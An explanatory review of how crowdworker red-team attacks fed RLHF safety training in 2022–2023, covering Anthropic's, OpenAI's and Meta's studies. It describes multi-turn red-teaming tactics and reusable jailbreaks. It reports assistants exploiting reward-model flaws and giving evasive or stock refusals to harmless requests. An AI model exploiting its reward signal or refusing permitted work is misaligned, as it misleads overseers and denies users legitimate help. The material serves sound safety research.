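# Human red-team data in the safety training of early RLHF assistants, 2022 to 2023

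## How people's attacks on a chatbot become training data

Red teaming a chatbot means trying to make it produce harmful output, in order to find, measure or reduce its failures. In 2022 and 2023, the AI developers Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta paid people to do this to their chat assistants and used the results in training. The attackers wrote adversarial prompts, which are messages meant to draw harmful or forbidden output from a model, such as an insult or help with a crime. Developers could also have used a model to write the attacks, as Ethan Perez and colleagues had shown early in 2022 that one language model could write attacks on another.

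A record of an attack can enter training at several points, and what the assistant learns from it depends on where it enters. This section therefore describes the training method first.

### Training an assistant on human judgments

All four developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a model of human preferences. The process starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet and will continue almost anything, including insults. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI retrained to follow instructions.

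OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Each pair is one comparison, made up of a prompt, two answers, and a human choice between them.

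The comparisons train a separate model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. (Anthropic's name for it is "preference model".) Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, averaged over all comparisons:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts the gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a person would pick the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer a contractor chose and −0.5 to the one she rejected. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the predicted probability of her choice is about 88%. The loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If she had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −2, the predicted probability about 12% and the loss about 2.13, and this comparison would push on the reward model more than seven times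 as hard. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 would give the same results as 1.5 and −0.5, because only the gap matters.

Reward models predict the choices of a particular group of people, who don't always agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contractors agreed on which of two responses was better about 73% of the time, and that reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors left out of their training data 69.6% of the time.

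In the last step the assistant answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers. Because an assistant under this pressure can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

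total reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to answer y after prompt x. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model incurs a penalty of 2.3β. If β is small, the penalty can restrain training very little. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the account of Anthropic's first such assistant. The drift from the starting model, which β multiplies, usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, compared with a gap of two points in the example above. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

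Developers also used two simpler techniques. One was rejection sampling, which means drawing several answers and keeping those that the reward model scores best, either when someone is using the model or to make training data. Bai and colleagues usually drew 16. Rejection sampling magnifies the effects of both correct and incorrect scores from the reward model. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt one time in five, and the reward model scores harmful answers low, a harmful one gets through only when all 16 draws are harmful, which almost never happens. But if the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer above the others, one harmful draw is enough, and the chance of at least one in 16 is 97%.

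*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a helpful assistant. It then applied context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a prompt as it makes with that prompt. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often steered away from harmful behavior. Anthropic's RLHF runs started from a model distilled in this way, so the model was already somewhat cautious before anyone's attacks entered the training data.

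### One adversarial prompt, four uses

A red-teamer might tell the assistant that a retiring colleague loves being teased, then ask for a line for his card that makes fun of his stammer. The assistant would offer two answers, one supplying the joke and one saying that it cannot help.

The exchange can become a comparison in which a worker marks the refusal as better than the joke. Training then adjusts the reward model until it scores the refusal higher. The assistant itself has not yet changed. The record does not contain a third possible answer, a fond line about the colleague's terrible coffee that leaves the stammer alone, so nothing in this comparison trains the reward model to score that line above a flat refusal. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem with their own red-team data, in which workers made conversations more harmful by picking the more harmful answer at each turn. They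 wrote that such data "only tells models what *not* to do", and they thought that a bare refusal was probably enough to earn a very good score on red-team prompts. A reward model that scores refusals this way encourages false refusals, in which the assistant mistakenly refuses harmless requests on safety grounds.

A contractor could instead write the line about the coffee, and the developer could add it to the supervised fine-tuning data as a demonstration. The assistant would then train on a kind of answer it had not produced by itself. But a demonstration contains no information about worse answers, so it can't show whether the cruel joke is worse than the curt refusal. Askell and colleagues compared learning from preferences with imitation on a range of tasks. Learning from preferences did clearly better where answers fell on a scale of quality, and about the same where an answer simply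 passed or failed. Demonstrations may therefore teach nearly as much as comparisons when all that matters is whether the assistant refuses an attack, but the quality of an answer to the retirement card request looks more like a matter of degree.

For reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the request and discards both answers. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the answers come from the current assistant, training can correct mistakes that no worker ever saw. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and Bai and colleagues used the prompts from their comparisons plus several hundred thousand written by a language model. However, this training also reinforces the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives a high score to a joke about the stammer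 so long as the tone is affectionate, training will make affectionate jokes about stammers more common. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly favored some polished but subtly wrong answers, written by people, over honest ones. They took this as a sign that the reward models were not adversarially robust, and they warned that reinforcement learning may exploit any such weakness.

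Finally, the developer can keep the request out of training and use it as a test item. The measurement is valid only if neither the request nor a near copy of it has entered training by one of the other routes. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. The equivalent for red-team data would be a split by attacker. A random split would put one worker's favorite trick in both sets, and the assistant could pass the test because it had been trained on that trick.

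### Average failure and the attacker who keeps looking

Researchers usually report test results as a violation rate, the share of test prompts for which the model's answer breaks the safety guidelines. When the same workers wrote the training and test prompts under the same instructions, a low rate is evidence that the model resists familiar kinds of attack, but much weaker evidence that it resists kinds nobody tried during collection.

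A further problem, even with familiar attacks, is that a violation rate is an average, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% is a large improvement for ordinary purposes, but someone who made 100 independent attempts at 1% would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sees the answers can drop prompts that fail and vary those that nearly worked, which raises the chance of success above 63%. On the other hand, the model's violations might all come from kinds of prompts the attacker never thinks to try, in which case all 100 attempts would fail. A 1% rate is consistent with either case. A success may also lead to more than one harmful answer, because some adversarial prompts are jailbreaks, which get a safety-trained model to comply with requests it normally refuses and can often be reused.

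Measuring how well a model withstands people searching for failures therefore requires a different test, which records how long a motivated person needs to find one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that this time increased after training on attacks, while the miss rate on ordinary text barely changed.

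### Breaking and fixing before RLHF assistants

Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) had been training models on people's attacks for some years by then. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted the routine in the title from secure programming. They built a classifier, a model that labels a message as safe or offensive, and asked crowdworkers to break it by writing messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. They retrained the classifier on most of those messages, kept the rest for testing, and had the workers attack the new version. They did this three times, collecting 1,000 successful attacks each time.

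Workers could earn up to five points in a sitting, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, and they had to change their methods as they went. When Dinan and colleagues asked people for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% of the messages contained profanity. By the third round of attacks, 1.2% did, and nearly one in ten contained the word "not".

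The test scores show how far each round of training carried over to the next. They are F1 scores for offensive messages, on a scale from 0 to 100. A classifier's score falls when it misses offensive messages or flags inoffensive ones.

| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on round 1 | 71.8 | 0 (by design) | 32.1 |
| Trained on rounds 1–2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 (by design) |
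| Trained on rounds 1–3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros are uninformative because a message counted as a successful attack only if it got past the classifier then in place. The 32.1 is more informative, since the round 3 messages were written to beat a later classifier than the one trained on round 1. That earlier classifier scored 71.8 on unseen messages from its own round, more than twice its score on round 3. Training on round 3 attacks closed much of the gap on attacks from that round.

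Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply instead of a standalone message. The average score against the best classifier from the three rounds went back up to 2.89. A reply can be harmless by itself but cruel as a response to what the other person has just said, and none of the 3,000 earlier attacks were of this kind.

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) collected 5,784 conversations of 14 turns each, in which workers attacked chatbots. The workers marked each of the chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. The safest system combined BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, with a classifier trained on these conversations. Whenever the classifier flagged a message from either side, the system changed the subject. On a fixed set of 180 attack dialogues, BlenderBot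 alone gave safe replies 55% of the time, and the combined system 94.4%. The researchers also tried training the chatbot to change the subject without a filter, using training examples in which the answer to imitate was a change of subject. That reached 78.3%, while the same classifiers used as a filter reached 83.9%.

The 94.4% result applies to familiar attacks, because workers had produced the 180 test dialogues under the same procedure as the training data. Xu and colleagues attributed their classifier's lead over others to its training data, which was the most similar to the test. The dialogues were also fixed in advance, so no attacker could react to the defended system's replies. During collection the workers could react, and this helped them. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance, which compounds to roughly a fivefold rise between the second utterance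 and the fourteenth. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), a longer early version of the study, suggests that the workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to. Xu and colleagues asked whether a failure rate of 5.6% under attack was acceptable in a deployed system. At that rate, an attacker who made a dozen independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

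Neither project used RLHF. InstructGPT did, in March 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of its prompts from ordinary customers. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, even when a customer asked for something harmful, and they prioritized harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The resulting model usually followed instructions even if that could lead to harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked for it. A month later, Bai and colleagues wrote that perhaps the main difference between InstructGPT and their own assistant was that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues, citing Dinan's work, had already proposed to address the problem by having labelers search for the model's worst behavior, label what they found, and add it to the training data.

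## Anthropic's first harmless assistant, April 2022

Anthropic did on a large scale what Ouyang and colleagues had proposed. Bai and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They did not define harm for the workers and hoped that varied judgments from many people would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

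Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic invited people in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Others came from the freelance site Upwork. About 30 regulars received tasks all the time, while a larger group received tasks less often, mainly for red-teaming. Of the 143 people who answered a demographic survey, 113 were white and two were under 25.

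### How conversations moved toward harm

Workers typed a message, saw two answers, and picked one, which became the next line of the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with a text and picked the more helpful answer. In the red-team task, Anthropic told them to make the assistant behave badly, and they picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic reversed these red-team choices for training, counting the rejected answer as the better one.

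Suppose a worker asks for help spreading a rumor about a colleague. One answer suggests whom to tell first, and the other warns that the rumor could get the colleague fired. The worker picks the first. This comparison trains the reward model to score the warning higher, but the conversation continues from the answer the worker picked, in which the assistant has already agreed to help. The next two answers will probably both offer more help. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and by the last one the worker was often choosing between two harmful answers.

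Bai and colleagues set the task up this way so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which also suited a separate study of the attacks that Anthropic published that August. They also chose this setup because some workers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harmful answers and then pick the less harmful one, and their mistakes ended up in the data.

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred an answer. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the rest equal weight, so a clear choice between two insults counted as much as a choice between criminal advice and a refusal. The attacks also varied widely. Anthropic suggested that its regular workers ask questions with false premises, and invited them to treat confident factual errors as harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the public version of the data in *Beyond the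 Safety Bundle* and found attacks involving racism, theft, drugs and violence, but also questions about alphabet soup and the direction of time.

### Which models the workers attacked

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages, with a different kind of model answering in each.

| Model that answered | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with context distillation only | 44,000 | 42,000 |
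| The same model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the first stage, when the model's only safety training was the distilled prompt. The 2,000 from the second stage were the only ones from a system that had learned from earlier attacks, because the reward model that picked its answers had trained on the first-stage data. During the third stage, which lasted about five weeks, Anthropic often had several RLHF models talking to workers at once but collected no red-team comparisons from them. The harmlessness comparisons in the data Anthropic later published come only from the base model.

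Dinan and colleagues had found that training on one round of attacks carries over poorly to later rounds, and nearly all of Anthropic's red-team comparisons are first-round attacks. The training data is therefore missing the attacks people would try against an assistant that already refuses obvious requests. Reinforcement learning only partly makes up for this, because people wrote the attacks for a weaker assistant, and the reward model learned to score from that assistant's answers.

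Bai and colleagues tested what further rounds of data collection can add by training two assistants for helpfulness on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only first-stage data, the other used equal parts from all three stages, and everything else was the same. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. The same experiment was not possible for harmlessness because there were no third-stage red-team comparisons.

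### A reward with almost no brake

For reinforcement learning, the reward was:

total reward = reward-model score − 0.001 × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current assistant and the starting model. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the assistant's own answers.

The penalty is usually less than 0.1, which hardly matters, since a lead of 0.1 in reward-model score corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. But a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of 100, which is large. At that divergence, the assistant's typical answer is about e^100, or 10^43, times as likely as it was under the starting model. In most runs an answer could be at most 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and at that length each token would on average have become a little more than twice as likely. The divergence would have to reach 2,000 for the penalty to cancel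 a two-point lead in score. Picking the best of 64 answers from the starting model corresponds to a divergence of only about 4.2, or a penalty of 0.004.

The assistant's behavior depended almost entirely on the reward model's scores and on how long training ran. Training also maximized the average score, which is poorly suited to preventing rare, serious failures. If one of 100 answers is harmful and scores −4, replacing it with an answer that scores 2 adds 6 points to the total. Raising each of the other 99 scores by 0.1 adds 9.9 points, so the small improvements raise the average more. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, apart from simplicity and earlier practice. They expected that a heavier penalty for bad behavior might improve the worst answers, but they did not try it.

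### Stock replies to sensitive questions

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

Anthropic's researchers reached this view by scoring an assistant's answers to helpfulness prompts and red-team prompts separately as training went on. They compared these scores with the reward model's scores for answers in the comparison data. On helpfulness prompts, the assistant's scores fell within the normal range for that data. On red-team prompts, they were at the top end of the range, where the reward model had few examples to rely on. The researchers expected an assistant with these scores to be "very difficult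 to red-team, but not very helpful".

Anthropic's researchers argued that refusing mostly requires recognizing a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being helpful. One of their side experiments supports this. They measured how far a model's internal activity on a new prompt lay from its activity on helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples, the best version of this measure scored a random red-team prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten red-team prompts as examples, a simple classifier using the same internal activity reached 94%. The ten examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the result applies to familiar kinds of attack. It still suggests that a model needed far fewer than 44,000 red-team comparisons to recognize those attacks.

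Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would respond to a harmful request by explaining why it is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. They called this a "hostage negotiator". The assistant could learn little of this from their data, because after the first turn the workers had usually steered the conversation away from any good answer.

The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues suggests that good answers were rare. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 exchanges marked in the public data as the more harmless of a pair. In 11.8% of them, the assistant refused on safety grounds or helpfully explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it had failed, such as by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. In the remaining 43.7%, the answer was harmful and had been chosen only because the other one was worse. The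 auditors labeled each exchange only once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

A comparison between two harmful answers still gives the reward model correct information about which is worse. But fewer than one in eight of the winning answers could have served as examples of a good answer, and some of those were bare refusals. The confused answers may also have damaged the reward model's training, which included thousands of comparisons in which a confused answer beat a harmful one.

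Some of the finished assistant's answers fit this pattern. When asked a hostile question about homeless people, it replied that it did not understand the question. When someone asked how to poison a partner, it said it was just an automated assistant and could not provide that information. LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had answered the same request by telling the user not to do it and asking what the problem was, which is closer to negotiation. For every prompt, Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so these examples were not picked as the worst cases.

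To fix this, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which they said partially solved the problem. This changed how often the assistant was trained on each kind of request, but it added no good answers to harmful requests. In the final run, they also tracked how often the assistant gave a higher probability to the better answer in held-out pairs. This did not seem to improve for harmlessness pairs, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

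Anthropic's researchers recommended that others training harmless assistants have workers mostly choose the answer that moves the conversation in a better direction. They planned to do the same, with clearer instructions to prevent the earlier confusion. Later, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic relied on written principles to address evasiveness.

### Is there a real conflict between helpful and harmless?

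Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness data and harmlessness (red-team) data, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, which means that what they learned from one often favored the wrong answer in the other. Large models trained on both datasets did well on both. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness data by ten reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest.

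They suspected that a mixed reward model may first classify a conversation as one kind or the other and then score it accordingly. If so, the model would judge replies to an innocent question that resembles an attack by the standard for attacks, under which a flat refusal scores well. That would explain the stock replies, but they did not test the idea.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested something close to it by training three small models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the public data. They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that an overcautious model might refuse. Models trained on helpfulness data alone refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts and almost none of the safe ones. When the training data also included the red-team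 comparisons, the models refused between 44% and 63% of the unsafe prompts and between 16% and 34% of the safe ones.

The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". Some group names, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the red-team part of the data than in the helpfulness part. When the auditors removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts dropped from 34% to 23%. OPT's dropped too, but Pythia's rose slightly, so these terms account for only part of the problem. The auditors counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their count includes some responses where the model was confused rather than refusing. Their models were also less than a tenth the size of Anthropic's largest. The experiment shows what a small model can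 learn from this data, but it doesn't measure how often Anthropic's own assistant refused safe requests.

The two groups disagree about how fundamental the conflict is. Bai and colleagues attributed it partly to how they collected data and observed that it shrank in larger reward models, but they expected that some of it was real and that caution would always reduce performance a little. Chehbouni and colleagues think the apparent contradiction comes mainly from leaving ethical considerations to the final stages of development. They also object that later papers treat the trade-off as an inevitable result of making models safe, when it may come from crude objectives or poor data. The mixture experiment can't settle the disagreement, because its red-team comparisons contained so few answers that were both harmless and useful. A dataset full of good explanations would have more in common with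 the helpfulness data, and the conflict would probably look smaller.

### What the workers preferred

Bai and colleagues compared finished assistants by having workers chat with two at once. Both assistants answered at every turn, and the worker's choice between the answers counted as a win for one assistant. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means about 76%.

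The assistant trained on both helpfulness and red-team data was much less harmful than the one trained for helpfulness alone, which was far easier to red-team. This is the main evidence that the red-team data worked. Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only assistant, though the combined assistant still did well.

The order reversed in a separate comparison with professional writers. Workers preferred the combined assistant's answers to the writers' answers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only assistant's 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues presumed that the order changed because the writers' prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations. They described many of the prompts as "softball questions". Few were adversarial, so the result provides little evidence about how the assistants behave under attack.

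Elo scores are also relative. An assistant that always gave a slightly milder version of the other assistant's harmful answer would win every harmlessness comparison, even though all its answers were harmful. The harmlessness scores therefore can't be converted into a violation rate, and they don't show how often a determined worker could still get a harmful answer from the better assistant.

The judges were crowdworkers, as were the people who had supplied the attacks and the training labels. When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These comparisons may have been unusually difficult, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had agreed with one another about 73%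 of the time. Anthropic had selected its workers for lively, well-written conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and had not screened them for agreement. A high harmlessness score means that an assistant suited this group's idea of harm.

Xu and colleagues' attack dialogues provided a check from outside this group. Anthropic's reward model gave significantly lower scores to the replies labeled unsafe, so it had learned something about harm that carried over to other people's attacks. But the test only covered how the reward model scored existing replies, and the assistant did not have to answer any of the attacks itself.

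### Testing the reward model

To measure how much the assistant learned to exploit errors in the reward model, Bai and colleagues split the data from the first two stages in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score highly on one reward model and scored its answers with the other as well. A rise in only the first model's score would suggest that the assistant was exploiting that model's errors rather than giving better answers.

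The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. They then diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher scores. By then the assistant was partly exploiting flaws in that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Bai and colleagues pointed out that this test would miss any weaknesses that the two reward models shared, because both scores would then rise together. This is a particular concern for the red-team data. Both halves contained attacks by the same crowd on nearly the same model, so a kind of attack that nobody had tried would be missing from both. The test can show whether the assistant has exploited accidents of one sample of comparisons, but not how it would respond to attacks that were never collected.

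In a more direct check, workers compared versions of the final assistants from different points in training. The gains in helpfulness were much smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the assistant wrote one answer at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas with the workers it continued conversations that included its own earlier answers. It also does this in an attack over several turns, but this check measured only helpfulness.

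Anthropic's researchers based their remark that the reward models were not adversarially robust on a small set of hand-written test cases. The reward model picked the better answer in 86% of them, but in three cases it was confidently wrong. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a fluent account of American presidential elections with subtle errors to an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, whereas the reward model had trained only on answers from models. Ordinary human writing with a few mistakes was enough to produce these errors, without any elaborate search.

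The harmlessness result covers attacks by crowdworkers who typed messages in a chat window, followed their own ideas of harm, and could adapt to the assistant's answers. Against such attacks, an assistant trained on earlier ones of the same kind did clearly better than one trained without them. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially studied average behavior and had not addressed worst-case robustness. For that they pointed to methods such as the automated attacks of Perez and colleagues, which they had not yet tried on the assistant. They had already noticed that the assistant was more likely to produce offensive or potentially harmful text when asked to imitate a style of writing.

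## Anthropic's release of 38,961 red-team dialogues, August 2022

In August 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 red-team attacks, each with the attacker's own rating of how well it had worked. The company's April results had shown which of two assistants workers found less harmful, but not how often attacks succeeded. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, and compares how well twelve models resisted them.

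### Twelve models and 324 attackers

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Anthropic told them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to keep each attack to one topic. It also suggested a few topics and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant material. For each attack, the worker briefly described the plan, held a conversation that usually lasted one to four turns, and rated the attack's success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task of five conversations.

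As in the April study, workers picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn, so they had twice as many chances to get a harmful answer. This makes the success rates hard to convert into violation rates. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, a worker has a 19% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in a single turn and a 57% chance over four turns.

Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. There were four types:

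- The plain model was a language model with one example conversation in front of it, so that it would answer like an assistant.
- The prompted model had the fourteen example conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote, or had gone through context distillation on them.
- The rejection sampling model drew 16 answers from the prompted model and showed workers the two that the reward model scored as least harmful.
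- The RLHF model was the prompted model after reinforcement learning against the reward model.

Each type came in three sizes, measured in parameters. The number of attacks on each was:

| Model type | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

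Nearly half of the attacks targeted the largest prompted model, because Anthropic needed them to train reward models. Anthropic then used those reward models to pick answers in rejection sampling, train the RLHF models, and grade the conversations in the study.

### Results on two measures

The first measure is the attacker's own rating. Ratings clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

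The second is the harmlessness score. The reward model scored each of the assistant's answers in light of the conversation so far, and Ganguli and colleagues kept the lowest score in each conversation, so the measure reflects the assistant's worst moment. A lower score means a more harmful answer. Attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower scores, but the scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. The two measures also gave different results:

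| | Attackers' ratings | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and prompted models | No discernible difference | Little difference, though the plain model looked less harmful at 52 billion parameters |
| Hardest type to attack | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, level with RLHF at 52 billion |
| Larger RLHF models | No clear trend | Less harmful with size |
| Larger models of other types | No clear trend | Flat |

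Ganguli and colleagues were surprised that the prompt did not help, because it had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with a fixed set of text openings, especially in large models. They suggested that the fixed openings were less adversarial than people in a conversation. If so, the earlier tests had overstated how much protection the prompt gave.

They also found it odd that the plain model scored as less harmful than the prompted one only at the largest size. One possible reason is that the reward model had trained on comparisons of the prompted model's answers. In each comparison, the answer the worker picked was labeled the worse of the two, and the conversations contain the picked answers. The reward model had therefore learned to give those answers low scores, but it had no such training on the plain model's answers.

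Rejection sampling performed best on both measures, but Ganguli and colleagues thought its answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive. An attacker who gets an evasive answer will report that the attack failed, and the same kind of answer would not help a user with an ordinary question.

Rejection sampling and RLHF both raised the average harmlessness score, but both still produced many conversations with very low scores. In one published example, the RLHF model went along with a harmful request for several turns, making up information, before it refused.

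### Do larger RLHF models resist attack better?

Ganguli and colleagues state in their abstract that RLHF models are "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale". Anthropic repeated the claim in a summary of the work for a policy audience. The only evidence for the claim is the harmlessness score.

That is a weak basis because the score is close to what the RLHF models were trained to maximize. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that good scores were expected by design. A larger assistant could score better because it is safer, or because it has become better at writing what the reward model scores highly, which Bai and colleagues had already shown can happen late in training. Scores would rise in either case, but attackers would be expected to succeed less often only if the assistant were safer, and the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

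Noise alone probably does not explain the lack of a trend. Each RLHF model faced at least 2,292 attacks, and the average of that many independent ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 has a standard error of at most about 0.04. The true uncertainty is larger because the ratings were not independent (a few workers supplied most of them), but a big improvement with model size would still have been easy to detect.

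However, the ratings don't record how much effort an attack took. A worker who got an insult on the first try and one who needed four turns of careful work might both have entered a 4. A worker who ran into refusals could also have switched to an easier approach partway through and then reported success. Larger RLHF models might have been harder to attack in ways the ratings missed. Redwood Research's measure, the time a person needs to find a failure, would have suited the question better.

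The size comparison is also complicated because Anthropic trained each assistant with a reward model of the same size. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, so the improvement in scores could come from the better reward model, the larger assistant or both.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between attackers explained their results. The main results held in a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill, how harmful the planned attack was, and whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork. This makes it unlikely that the largest RLHF models simply faced weaker attackers, but it doesn't solve the problem that the models had been trained on the measure used to evaluate them. Independent reviewers could have judged conversations with RLHF models of all three sizes without knowing which model each came from. Anthropic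 hired reviewers, but only for conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models.

The claim therefore holds for the reward model's scores across three sizes of Anthropic's models, but the red-teamers did not report that larger RLHF models were harder to attack.

### What the workers tried and what they missed

About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the published set, though large, mostly reflects the habits of a fairly small group. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others, as measured by how low they could push the harmlessness score.

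Some Mechanical Turk workers saved effort by using fill-in-the-blank templates that asked for an insult about one group after another. The platform pays by the task, which rewards speed, and a template lets a worker produce any number of attacks without thinking about whether they work. A hundred near-copies add far less to training than a hundred different attacks, and in testing they can inflate or deflate the success rate, depending on how the model handles that one request.

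Anthropic had reviewers label the topics of a random sample of 1,000 attacks. The five most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but nonviolent behavior such as lying and cheating. Attacks of the last kind succeeded relatively often, which Ganguli and colleagues thought might be because they are subtler. A request for a slur is easier to recognize than a request for help with a white lie that becomes slightly more serious at each turn.

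Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, sorted the whole collection by topic. They used software that groups similar texts, which placed 27,596 of the conversations into 38 topics and left the other 11,365 unassigned. They then matched the topics by hand to broad categories of risk, and kept the three categories where the result agreed well with the human labels. Counting only the top rating as success, their figures work out as follows:

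| Category | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as help with crime | 12,397 | 28% |
| Discrimination and hateful content | 9,907 | 21% |
| Information hazards, such as private data | 1,713 | 18% |

Harandizadeh and colleagues also found that the reward model scored successful information hazards as less harmful than successful attacks in the other two categories. Training on those scores would have penalized an assistant less for giving out private information than for using a slur. There were only 309 such attacks, however, so the comparison is rough. Before publication, Anthropic had also removed conversations that appeared to contain addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers, and those may well have included some of the most harmful examples.

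Other kinds of attack are missing because nobody tried them. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. They thought people with more technical expertise might have tried this. They had also chosen not to suggest it in the instructions, to avoid limiting people's creativity.

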